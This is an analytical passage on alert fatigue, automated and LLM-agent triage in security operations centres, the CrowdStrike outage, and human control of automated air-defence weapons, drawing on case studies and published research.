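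Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes how analysts in Bangalore noticed the intrusion from the first alert and warned the main security team in Minneapolis, which did not react. The alerts on 2 December led to a second warning, which also went unheeded. None of the people Bloomberg interviewed could explain why.

Alert fatigue is one possible reason Target's security team in Minneapolis did not act on FireEye's warnings. FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and Senate Commerce Committee staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. An analyst at the research firm Forrester warned in *Target Breach* that hindsight makes the important alerts look obvious, and asked how many others the team was receiving. Nobody has published that number.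 Better ranking would not have helped much, because these alerts already had the highest urgency on FireEye's scale, as the analyst noted.

The evidence for a failed handover is stronger. The Bangalore team read the alert but could not, or did not, stop the intrusion, and the Minneapolis team it warned left no known record of a decision. The Minneapolis team may have been overwhelmed, judged the warning false, or assumed that someone else was handling it. If it had been required to acknowledge each warning and record what it did, the Bangalore team could have seen that nobody had taken this one up. Patriot operators already acknowledge engagement orders in this way.

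The luxury retailer Neiman Marcus is a clearer case of fatigue from the same period. According to *Target ignored its own warning system*, intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms at the company, which staff ignored because they thought they were false positives.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes software for business phone calls and says it has more than 600,000 companies as customers. In March 2023 attackers tampered with its desktop app, so customers who installed an official update also installed malicious code.

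The security company SentinelOne (2023) saw a sudden rise in detections of 3CX's app from 22 March. Its software detected suspicious behaviour when the app ran, and by default it blocked and quarantined the app. Customers compared these warnings on 3CX's public forum. Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* reports that they soon decided SentinelOne had made a mistake and created exceptions that let the app run. These exceptions allowed an attack that the software had stopped to continue.

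3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In an email to The Register, quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said staff had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. It found nothing, so they considered the alert false, which he said was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps for internet calls). They checked again a few days later and got the same result.

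A clean scan was weak evidence that the alert was false, because SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran, which a scan of the file can miss. If scanners overlooked, say, half of all newly altered programs, a clean result would only halve the odds that the alert was real. Repeating the scan a few days later would add little unless the scanners had been updated to recognise the program by then. 3CX could have settled the question by examining what its app was doing on an affected computer or by asking SentinelOne what it had detected.

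Nobody had clearly taken responsibility for investigating the alerts. Forum moderators told customers to contact SentinelOne themselves, TechTarget reported. One customer asked 3CX to contact SentinelOne directly and share the answer. A 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. But 3CX was in the best position to investigate, because it had built the app and could find out what had changed.

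On 29 March the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported the attack. 3CX's *Security incident update* begins its account with a third party's report that day, although Galea's email shows that the company already knew about SentinelOne's warnings. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* advised users of any antivirus product not to add exceptions for the most serious kinds of 3CX alert.

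Earlier false alarms probably contributed to this week of delay, because both the customers and 3CX's staff treated a false positive as the normal explanation. That assumption was reasonable, since most warnings about a well-known app from its official source are false, but they were wrong to act on it before anyone with access to the evidence had tested it. The number of alerts cannot explain the delay, since people had time to discuss the warnings on a forum.

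3CX has since opened a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers can post such warnings. Its staff promise to monitor them, take them up with the company whose software raised the alert, and report back.

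## Automated triage and containment in cyber security

SentinelOne's software correctly blocked the 3CX app, while FireEye's sometimes blocked harmless data. How much a security operations centre (SOC) should leave to software depends on how often the software makes mistakes and whether anyone would notice them.

### Scripts, filters and agents

The oldest form of automation is the response script, a fixed list of steps that software runs when a certain kind of alert arrives. For example, an account that logs in from two distant places within too short a time triggers an "impossible travel" alert. A script might then look up both network addresses, message the user to ask about the second login, and disable the account if the user does not recognise it. Somebody has to write every condition beforehand. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a triage system, includes the condition that the two places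 are more than 500 miles apart. A script is easy to check because it does the same thing every time, but it cannot handle a case its writer did not foresee.

A machine-learning filter derives its own conditions from past alerts that analysts have labelled, then closes new alerts that resemble the harmless ones. According to Ndichu and colleagues, typical inputs include the alert's type, source and frequency, the importance of the machine, and analysts' earlier decisions. The designer tries to remove as many alerts as possible while losing no more than a set share of the true ones, typically 2%.

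Some filters learn from analysts' actions. *CORTEX* cites one called AACT, which imitates those actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. Such a filter can also learn analysts' bad habits. For example, if a team has been closing one rule's alerts in bulk, the filter will learn to close them too, including any that signal a real attack.

The newest form is an agent built on a language model. It can search the SOC's records, form a hypothesis about what happened, look for more evidence and write a verdict with reasons. This lets it pursue questions that nobody scripted, but its reasoning is harder to predict.

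### What a filter hides

The detector in the earlier worked example raises 19 true and 1,000 false alerts a day. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter | Closed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 19 | 18.6 | 0.38 |
| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Precision | 2% | 27% | – |

Analysts now receive about 69 alerts a day, and more than a quarter are real. But the filter closes 0.38 real alerts a day, or about 139 a year, before anyone sees them. If each comes from a different attack, the filter hides about 139 attacks a year. An attack that sets off several alerts stays hidden only if the filter closes them all, but a filter that wrongly closes one alert will probably close similar ones too.

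An overloaded team would still be better off with this filter. At 15 minutes per alert, ten analysts can read 320 of the original 1,019 alerts a day. If they chose at random, they would leave about 13 true alerts unread every day, whereas the filter hides one every two or three days. A team that could read everything would have a harder choice, because the filter would save time but hide those 139 alerts.

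Better filters may exist. Ndichu and colleagues report that a filter tested on a company's own alerts kept 99.6% of the most critical ones. At that rate, the filter in the example would hide about 28 true alerts a year instead of 139. However, the result comes from a single organisation, and Tao Ban, who led the work, is also an author of the survey.

The filter's own figures would not reveal a problem, because 99.96% of the alerts it closes are false, so somebody has to check a sample. If an analyst reads 50 randomly chosen closed alerts a day, a true one will turn up about every 50 days. That recovers only about seven of the 139, so random checks are a poor way to find individual attacks.

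These checks are better at showing that a filter has deteriorated. If a change in the network made the filter lose 20% of true alerts instead of 2%, the same sample would contain a true alert about every five days. But even if 3,000 checks found no true alerts, the filter could still plausibly be losing up to 5% of them.

Planting alerts from simulated attacks is a faster test. If the filter passes 150 planted alerts without closing any, its loss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 2%. The test doesn't measure losses from attacks that nobody thought to simulate, so a SOC also needs random checks. Analysts doing these checks will miss some true alerts because true alerts are rare in the sample.

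### How one agent investigates an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIDA, an agent system that divides the work between four components. Three are language models with different instructions, and the fourth is an ordinary program. All four use a shared record that they can add to but not delete from.

1. The "Strategist" reads the alert and asks for the evidence it needs.
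2. The "Executor", the ordinary program, runs each search. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
3. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
4. The "Adversary" receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
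5. The "Judge" weighs both sides. It can decide the case or order another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing is not by itself evidence of a harmless explanation.

In one test, the alert was for a user's login to an email server from inside the network. The Strategist found seven successful logins in three minutes and concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that a malicious script was using the account. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert as a false positive.

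### Why the other designs missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA with five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and gave each system the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The systems had to search for their own evidence. The five designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, while AIDA missed 3.1%.

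The common designs often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. One of them, ReAct, chooses each search based on the last result. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, but only 30.3% when at least one did. A search can come back empty because the agent looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

Asking a model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. A design in which the model wrote itself verification questions corrected 25 wrong verdicts but turned 132 right ones wrong. The simplest of the five designs, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, performed best and used the least computing.

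The debate between AIDA's components contributed less than its structure suggests. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, correctly each time, but only to remove false alarms. The fall in missed attacks must therefore have come from how the Strategist gathered and judged evidence. The researchers had also tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated network, which may account for some of the gain.

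In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the researchers removed components one at a time. Removing the Adversary made no statistically significant difference and cut the amount of text the models processed by more than half.

The alerts may also have been unusually easy to separate. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on another network the same rules might produce mostly noise. Still, the test provides little evidence about hard cases. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges, but these numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

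Attack alerts made up 18% of this test, far more than in a real SOC. AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (about 1.2%), so 95% of its escalations were correct. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, as at the Illinois centre, the same error rates would produce about 117 false escalations for each true one, and fewer than 1% of escalations would be correct. AIDA would still reduce the queue by almost 99%.

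### Live alerts and prepared datasets

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested general-purpose models on two prepared sets of alerts. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov built a simpler agent, in which language models choose from prepared searches, summarise the results and give a verdict. The only detailed test on live alerts is in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), by Banstola, Irving and colleagues. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university security operations centre for 14 months and built an agent for it called the Companion.

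| System | Alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five common agent designs | Replayed, 1,247 | Missed 40% to 70% of attack alerts |
| AIDA | The same 1,247 | Missed 3% of attack alerts |
| GPT-5 | Prepared, 100 and 35 | Missed 2 of 50 true alerts in one set and 1 of 5 in the other |
| Eilertsen's agent, four models | One invented alert, 100 runs per model with attack logs | Recognised the attack in 81% to 100% of runs |
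| University Companion | Live, 108 | Analysts kept its verdict in 67% of cases; estimated time saving of 30% to 50% for the heaviest users |

GPT-5's overall accuracy was 98% on the larger set and 97% on the smaller one, though closing all 35 alerts in the smaller set as harmless would have scored 86%. Eilertsen and colleagues tested models repeatedly on the same logs, so their results show how consistent a model is but not how many different attacks it can recognise. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time, but it answered "uncertain" in every run without an attack, so an analyst would still have had to read every false alert.

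All four studies are published with methods that others can examine, but three tested systems that the researchers had built themselves. Vendors offer weaker evidence. *CORTEX* notes that companies such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed. Like Rapid7's accuracy figure, these claims mean little without knowing how many true alerts the product closed. Attackers can also try to mislead AI triage systems, so results on ordinary attack data may not hold against an opponent who knows how the system works.

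The university's time saving is also an estimate, because the researchers compared recorded times with analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand. Even a 50% saving would not clear every queue. The team in the earlier example, which can read 320 of its 960 alerts, could then read 640 and would leave a third unread.

### Whether the analyst's work becomes easier

The Companion searched the university's records and drafted reports, but it could not change anything in the SOC's systems. Analysts chose when to use it. The researchers compared 108 of its drafts with the reports that six analysts eventually filed.

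At first the analysts barely used the Companion. Its drafts described search results in words, and the analysts did not accept the descriptions even when they were correct. One analyst repeated every search by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the evidence came from. Analysts had used the Companion on three tickets in the roughly four weeks before the change, and they used it on 105 in the two months after.

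Screenshots let an analyst quickly confirm that a piece of evidence is genuine, but not that it supports the verdict. In one case, the alert linked to a page about a known malicious program as background information. The Companion reported the program as if it were on the computer in question, and looked it up. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the program was on the computer.

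Analysts reused at least some of the text in 98 of the 108 reports and copied it word for word in 35. They changed the verdict in a third of cases, so they were not simply agreeing by default. Of the 40 alerts that the Companion labelled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those involved a service that lets people connect to their own computers remotely. The analysts knew that students often used it, but the records available to the Companion did not show this.

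In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". These cases show that analysts will overrule an agent that warns too much, but not whether they would catch a draft that wrongly labelled an attack benign, which is the more serious mistake. A SOC could test this by planting alerts from simulated attacks with convincing but wrong drafts attached.

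*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Overall, the practitioners rated excessive reliance as the most serious of five risks, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that people could find that the tool works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more until the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it.

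Some interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although junior staff stand to gain most from its help. Banstola's university avoided part of this problem by limiting the Companion to experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the SOC. But analysts gain that experience partly by working through routine alerts. If an agent takes these over, new analysts may never learn enough to correct it. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared this to losing the ability to read a paper map.

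These are opinions, and none of these studies measured whether skills declined. A SOC could test this by having analysts investigate a few alerts each month without the agent and comparing their results over time. The findings so far suggest that agents make gathering evidence much easier and leave analysts with the harder job of judging the agent's finished argument.

### Confidence displays and explanations

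How a program presents its advice affects what people do with it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each, with AI recommendations. Every participant used four kinds of display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time | Changed their decision after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
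| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Short written explanation | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with a written explanation on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

The confidence bar alone did worst. Providing an explanation on request added less than a second. People read the written explanations quickly, but novices sometimes accepted them without question. The display that showed what would have changed the recommendation made people think harder, and they found it the most tiring.

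The experiment was small, with only four alerts per person for each display, and it had no group without explanations. The results do not separate acceptance of correct advice from acceptance of wrong advice. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Other research on AI advice has produced mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time without help and 48.8% with an AI prediction and an explanation. Adding the explanation to the prediction made them more confident but no more accurate. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Text explanations did not clearly have this effect.

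The disagreement may arise because a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. AIDA's Strategist labelled an ordinary email login an attack with 95% confidence. Even an accurate figure can mislead an analyst who uses the wrong threshold. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert with a 40% chance of being real deserves investigation, but an analyst may see 40% and close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore propose showing the corrected probability with a recommendation based on how bad each error would be, and escalating the most uncertain cases automatically.

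*ContextBuddy* (2025) instead shows the analyst evidence for and against each type of intrusion, without giving a verdict. Its designers also discuss delaying the AI's advice until people have thought for themselves, but warn that experienced analysts may then rely on it too little. Withholding the verdict should make automation bias less likely, but it also gives up some of the time an agent could save.

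### Automatic containment

When software isolates a laptop, a program on the laptop blocks every network connection except the one to the security team. The laptop stays on, so analysts can still examine it, and they can reconnect it with a single command. Disabling an account prevents new logins, but a session already open may continue until somebody ends it.

An automated system can isolate a machine or disable an account in seconds, which is a clear advantage over a person when an intruder can spread within half an hour or less. However, isolation works only on machines that run the monitoring program, and disabling one account does not stop an intruder who has stolen another. Neither action can recover data that has already left the network.

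Practitioners disagree about how risky automated containment is. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account was "not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock it the next day, and that acting late was worse. Another considered automatic actions too risky. A SOC manager worried that software might isolate a critical server or block a business partner. The manager had seen a language model repeatedly flag the company's nightly backups as data theft.

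The rule for the best threshold can account for much of this disagreement. The threshold is again F/(F + M), where F is now the harm from containing a harmless machine and M is the harm from leaving an intruder alone. If M is 20 times F, as it might be for an ordinary laptop, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If isolating a hospital server would do five times as much harm as the suspected intrusion, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

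The filtered queue in the earlier example has a precision of 27%, which is high enough to justify automatically isolating the laptop but far too low for the server. Even for laptops, isolating a machine at every alert would interrupt about 50 innocent users a day. The harm might grow quickly if they lost patience and asked for exceptions, as 3CX's customers did. A SOC could reduce it by isolating machines automatically only when several signs indicate an attack, and by having an analyst review each isolation within a few minutes.

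The harm also depends on how many machines one decision affects. Mistakenly isolating one laptop is easy to reverse, but a faulty rule that isolates every laptop in a company could halt the company's work and leave the SOC with thousands of machines to check. A cap on how many machines software may isolate per hour without a person's approval would limit that damage, but it would also slow the response to a worm.

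### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a security update did more damage than most cyber attacks. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent new detection patterns to its Falcon security program on Windows computers around the world. The patterns were meant to detect attackers misusing a Windows feature through which programs exchange data, but computers that loaded them crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the content update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

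CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024 traces the crash to new content that contained a pattern for a 21st piece of information, when the Falcon program supplied only 20. Earlier content of the same type had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it. When Falcon tried to read the missing piece, it read memory it should not have. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

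CrowdStrike had software that checked content before release. But the checker was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information, and it approved the update. In its preliminary review, the company gave earlier successful releases as one reason for its confidence in this one. Its staff, like the volunteers who monitored a consistently reliable system in the complacency experiments, had seen few recent failures that might have made them suspicious.

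CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program gradually, and customers could choose to stay on an older version. But it sent detection content to everyone at once, to counter new attacks quickly. Customers who had delayed program updates therefore still received the faulty content.

Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. A security team can easily release an isolated laptop because it can still reach the machine remotely, but the faulty update cut off remote access to these computers.

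CrowdStrike added a check to stop Falcon from reading beyond the information supplied, corrected the software that approves content, and widened its tests. It began to release content in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and gave customers more control over when they receive it. It also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

Releasing the content in stages would probably have made the largest difference. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers and waited 15 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The wait would have delayed protection for the other computers, but the delay could be short because a crash is obvious within minutes. A faulty triage filter doesn't fail so visibly, so it could pass every stage of a gradual release while closing real alerts, unless somebody was planting test attacks or reading a sample of the alerts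 it had closed.

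## Who sets the rules under which the system acts

A missile crew with seconds to act may still approve or stop a shot, but other people have already decided what counts as an attack, what evidence can clear a suspect, and what happens if nobody answers a call. Airlines and hospitals were in a similar position in July 2024, when faulty content from CrowdStrike crashed their computers. Nobody there chose to load it, because CrowdStrike had decided long before to send detection content to every customer at once.

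### Decisions made before the alert

The Tornado shootdown of 2003 and an invented example of an ordinary locked account illustrate how many people help set the rules. In the invented example, an employee signs in from London at 9:00. At 9:20 she turns on a VPN, which relays her internet traffic through another place, and appears to sign in again from Rome. Her company's software treats this as impossible travel and disables her account within seconds.

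| Earlier decision | Tornado | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | Patriot's developers used missile criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet | A vendor's engineers wrote the travel rule and chose its default threshold |
| What can clear the suspect | Nobody had given the battery the codes for Mode 1 IFF | An administrator had not listed the VPN's servers as trusted |
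| When to act | Commanders issued rules of engagement that allowed self-defence | A security manager let the software disable staff accounts without asking |
| Who can check | Planners sent the battery ahead of its communications equipment | A contractor that runs the help desk put nobody on before 10:00 |

The Tornado's crew, the Patriot operators and the employee had no part in these decisions. In the lockout, nobody made a decision at 9:20.

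A software setting also affects every battery that uses it. If a developer had halved the rate at which Patriot's software mistook aircraft for missiles, the rate would have fallen at all of them, whereas a crew that became twice as good at catching the mistake would have helped only at its own battery.

Contractors and vendors set some of the rules, although they are outside the chain of command. A general can take seconds to order a battery to hold fire, but changing the criteria its software uses to classify an object as a missile requires a new release and new tests. A cyber security team may be unable to read its vendor's detection rule, but it is still responsible for the rule's effects because it can usually choose the threshold and the response.

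Early decisions do not settle every outcome. USS Sides was in the same waters as USS Vincennes and under the same regional command, but its captain judged Iran Air 655 harmless. The operator who shot down flight PS752 fired without the order that his rules required. The people who decide whether to fire can do better or worse than their instructions, though a shorter decision time gives them less chance to do better.

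### Where engagement authority sits

A force can give engagement authority to the battery, to the battalion above it, or to a headquarters that sees the whole airspace. The headquarters has more radars, flight plans and contact with other services, but it needs time to receive each engagement request and reply.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Of 100 suspicious tracks, 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. A battery that decides alone engages every missile in time but also fires on four of the aircraft. Headquarters would approve only one of those four shots, so asking first spares three aircraft. If headquarters answers too late for one missile in 100, about one missile gets through. If it answers too late for one in ten, nine missiles get through. Asking is then worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is more than three times as bad as letting a missile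 through.

The right level of command therefore depends on the target. A 30-second call fits into the 50 seconds a crew has against the subsonic missile in the earlier example, but not into the 6 seconds it has against the supersonic one. A force can let the battery decide whether to fire at missiles and require a higher command to approve shots at aircraft. The Air Force made no such distinction when it withdrew Patriot's authority in 2003, which made the batteries much less useful against ballistic missiles.

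Dividing authority by type of target has its own weakness, because somebody has to identify the type first. The Tornado appeared on the screen as a missile, so a divided rule would have given the decision to the battery, which had the least information.

Someone also has to decide in advance whether a failed call means acting or holding back. Under the rules in force when PS752 was shot down, the air defence operator was supposed to hold fire if no reply came. A force expecting a mass missile attack might choose the opposite rule, because otherwise an enemy could stop it from defending itself by jamming the radio. Cyber security teams face the same choice when software finds an intruder at 3 a.m. and the incident lead does not answer the phone.

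ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum on defences against drones that Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Pentagon, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

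The memorandum changes how quickly units get equipment but not the rules for using it. It still affects the earlier decisions, because one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That saves time, but Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles became dangerous in airspace full of friendly jets. To repeat the review in such a case, a reviewer would first have to recognise the busier airspace as a material change.

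### Standing orders for missiles and accounts

Air defence commanders issue weapons control orders (free, tight or hold), which tell crews in advance how to treat whole classes of target. Cyber security teams do something similar when they approve responses that software may carry out by itself.

| Order | A crew may fire at | A comparable instruction to security software |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | Disable any account that behaves suspiciously, unless it is on a list of exceptions |
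| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | Disable an account only on strong evidence, such as use of a password known to be stolen |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | Disable nothing until an incident lead gives the order |

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in whether the crew may fire on unidentified aircraft. For example, in a raid of 20 enemy drones in airspace with 200 friendly flights, a crew might identify 12 drones as hostile and 194 flights as friendly, leaving 8 drones and 6 flights unknown. Under weapons tight, the crew leaves all 14 alone and the 8 drones get through. Under weapons free, it may fire on all 14. The commander who chose the order decided, without seeing any of these aircraft on a screen, whether the crew could fire on the six friendly flights.

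None of the three orders would clearly have saved the Tornado. The software had labelled it a hostile missile, so weapons tight would have permitted the shot, and weapons hold still allows firing in self-defence. Such orders rely on how targets are labelled, so their effectiveness depends on the criteria used to label them.

Commanders normally revise weapons control orders as the battle changes, but security rules tend to stay as they are. A system's permission to lock accounts could easily last for years, like the exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied. A company could give each permission an end date, name the accounts it covers and cap lockouts per hour. It would also need someone on duty who can reverse the lockouts.

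### Has automation emptied human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Bode and Watts make the main academic case against relying on the person at the console. Debates about autonomous weapons usually concern future systems, but Bode and Watts studied air defence, where automation is decades old. A summary by Drone Wars UK (2021), the campaign group that helped publish the study, cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Bode and Watts catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and examined several well-known failures, including the shooting down of flight PS752.

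They argue that once software finds, tracks and ranks targets, the operator mostly watches and occasionally has to intervene. To intervene well, the operator must understand how the software chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening outside the shelter, and be able to question the software's choice. Speed and complexity make all three harder, so the operator keeps the formal power to decide but has little basis for overruling the software.

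Bode (2021), in a summary also titled *Meaning-less Human Control*, writes that decades of developing and using these systems have gradually reduced human control in particular situations. When states accept this limited human role as normal, it can become the standard for new weapons without anyone openly arguing for it. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, therefore urged the British government to acknowledge that automated weapons are already widely used and to learn from that experience.

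A defender of automation can reply that the study overlooks the control people exercise when they choose when to switch a system on, where to put it and what it may fire at. People can make those choices calmly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example from another kind of weapon. Anduril's Altius attack drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still approves each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Anduril's customers chose this restriction although the technology did not require it.

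The commander who decides when and where to use automatic mode has far more influence over the number of deaths than an operator with 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. If a ship uses automatic mode for one hour, while two friendly aircraft pass, the expected number of mistaken engagements is 0.002. If a battery uses it for 12 hours beside an airport with 60 flights an hour, the expected number is 0.72, or 360 times as many.

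But choosing in advance gives a person control only if they know what the system will do, the circumstances still resemble those they had in mind, and somebody can withdraw the permission when the circumstances change. Patriot operations in 2003 did not meet the first two conditions, because a tactical director misjudged what his order would do and batteries used a mode meant for mass missile attacks when many friendly aircraft were flying. Old security exclusions often fail to meet the third because nobody reviews them.

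The study by Bode and Watts also has limits. It examines well-known failures, which cannot show how often operators caught the machine's mistakes, and its catalogue of system features does not measure how crews use them. PS752 is a weak example of automation displacing judgement, since Iran itself attributed the shootdown to human error. The study also does not compare these systems with less automated air defence, whose gunners shot down many friendly aircraft during the Second World War.

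Hawley's evidence on Patriot is nonetheless good support for their description of the console. The reply is right that control can move to an earlier stage, but anyone who relies on this argument should be able to say who made the choice, what that person knew, and when someone last reviewed the choice.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares operators who take the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had limited control over it, to the crumple zone of a car. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator's blame similarly protects the system's reputation. She developed the idea from high-profile accidents and their press coverage, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner.

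The people closest to the launch button have not always been punished after a shootdown, so the idea only partly describes military practice.

| Shootdown | What happened to the people involved |
|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An adviser to the captain received a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense had withdrawn; the captain later received a medal for his time in command |
| Tornado, 2003 | U.S. Central Command found no negligence by the crew |
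| F/A-18, 2003 | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion's tactical director |
| PS752, 2020 | An Iranian military court gave its longest prison sentence to the missile unit's commander and convicted nine others |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Investigators faulted the captain's decision and also people throughout the chain of command |

The F/A-18 case fits Elish's account best, because the board that recommended the reprimand also faulted the Army's training. The inquiry into the Tornado case cleared the people who fired, so that case fits badly. Central Command stressed the Tornado's failed IFF, which also drew attention away from Patriot's software.

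In the PS752 case, by contrast, Iran says the man who fired broke the rules. If so, he had real control and bears some of the blame. He should not bear all of it, because someone else should have noticed the misaligned radar.

Elish's idea is better supported as a claim about who escapes blame. No published account reports a penalty for anyone who wrote Patriot's missile criteria, made automatic mode the default or sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. That may be partly because a reprimand needs one person and one identifiable failure. Each of those people contributed only a small part of the cause, and the last person to operate the system is usually the easiest to find.

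In cyber security, executives have sometimes taken the blame rather than analysts. Target's chief information officer and then its chief executive left in the months after the 2013 breach became public, while the analysts who had handled the warnings stayed anonymous. After the 2024 outage, the criticism went mainly to CrowdStrike. The company had not asked customers to approve the faulty content, so nobody could blame an operator for approving it. If customers had clicked "accept", CrowdStrike might have tried to share the blame with them.

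### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed published policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It covers three kinds of weapon:

- a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected;
- an operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it;
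- an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The operator-supervised kind is a subset of this one.

Patriot fits the first definition in semi-automatic mode and the second in automatic mode, so a crew can change the weapon's legal category by switching modes.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, American officials have deliberately left the phrase undefined because the right level depends on the situation. The policy does not require a person "in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version never used that term.

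Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Air defence is largely exempt, because the directive waives this approval for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to approve each shot. The exemption applies only if the targets are objects such as missiles. Testing, legal review and the duty of human judgement still apply.

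The exemption makes sense because requiring a person's approval would make some of these defences useless. But it also means that the systems that leave operators the least time avoid the most senior review of the choices made for them. Limiting the targets to objects protects people only if the software identifies those objects correctly, because what appears on a screen as a missile may be a crewed aircraft.

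The directive also does not settle what an operator's approval covers when a group of targets changes. Just Security describes an operator who sends drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then pursue each tank. In air defence, an operator might approve firing on a group of incoming drones just before a friendly aircraft strays among them.

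Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive allows waivers of the senior review and does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also asked for national law and a treaty.

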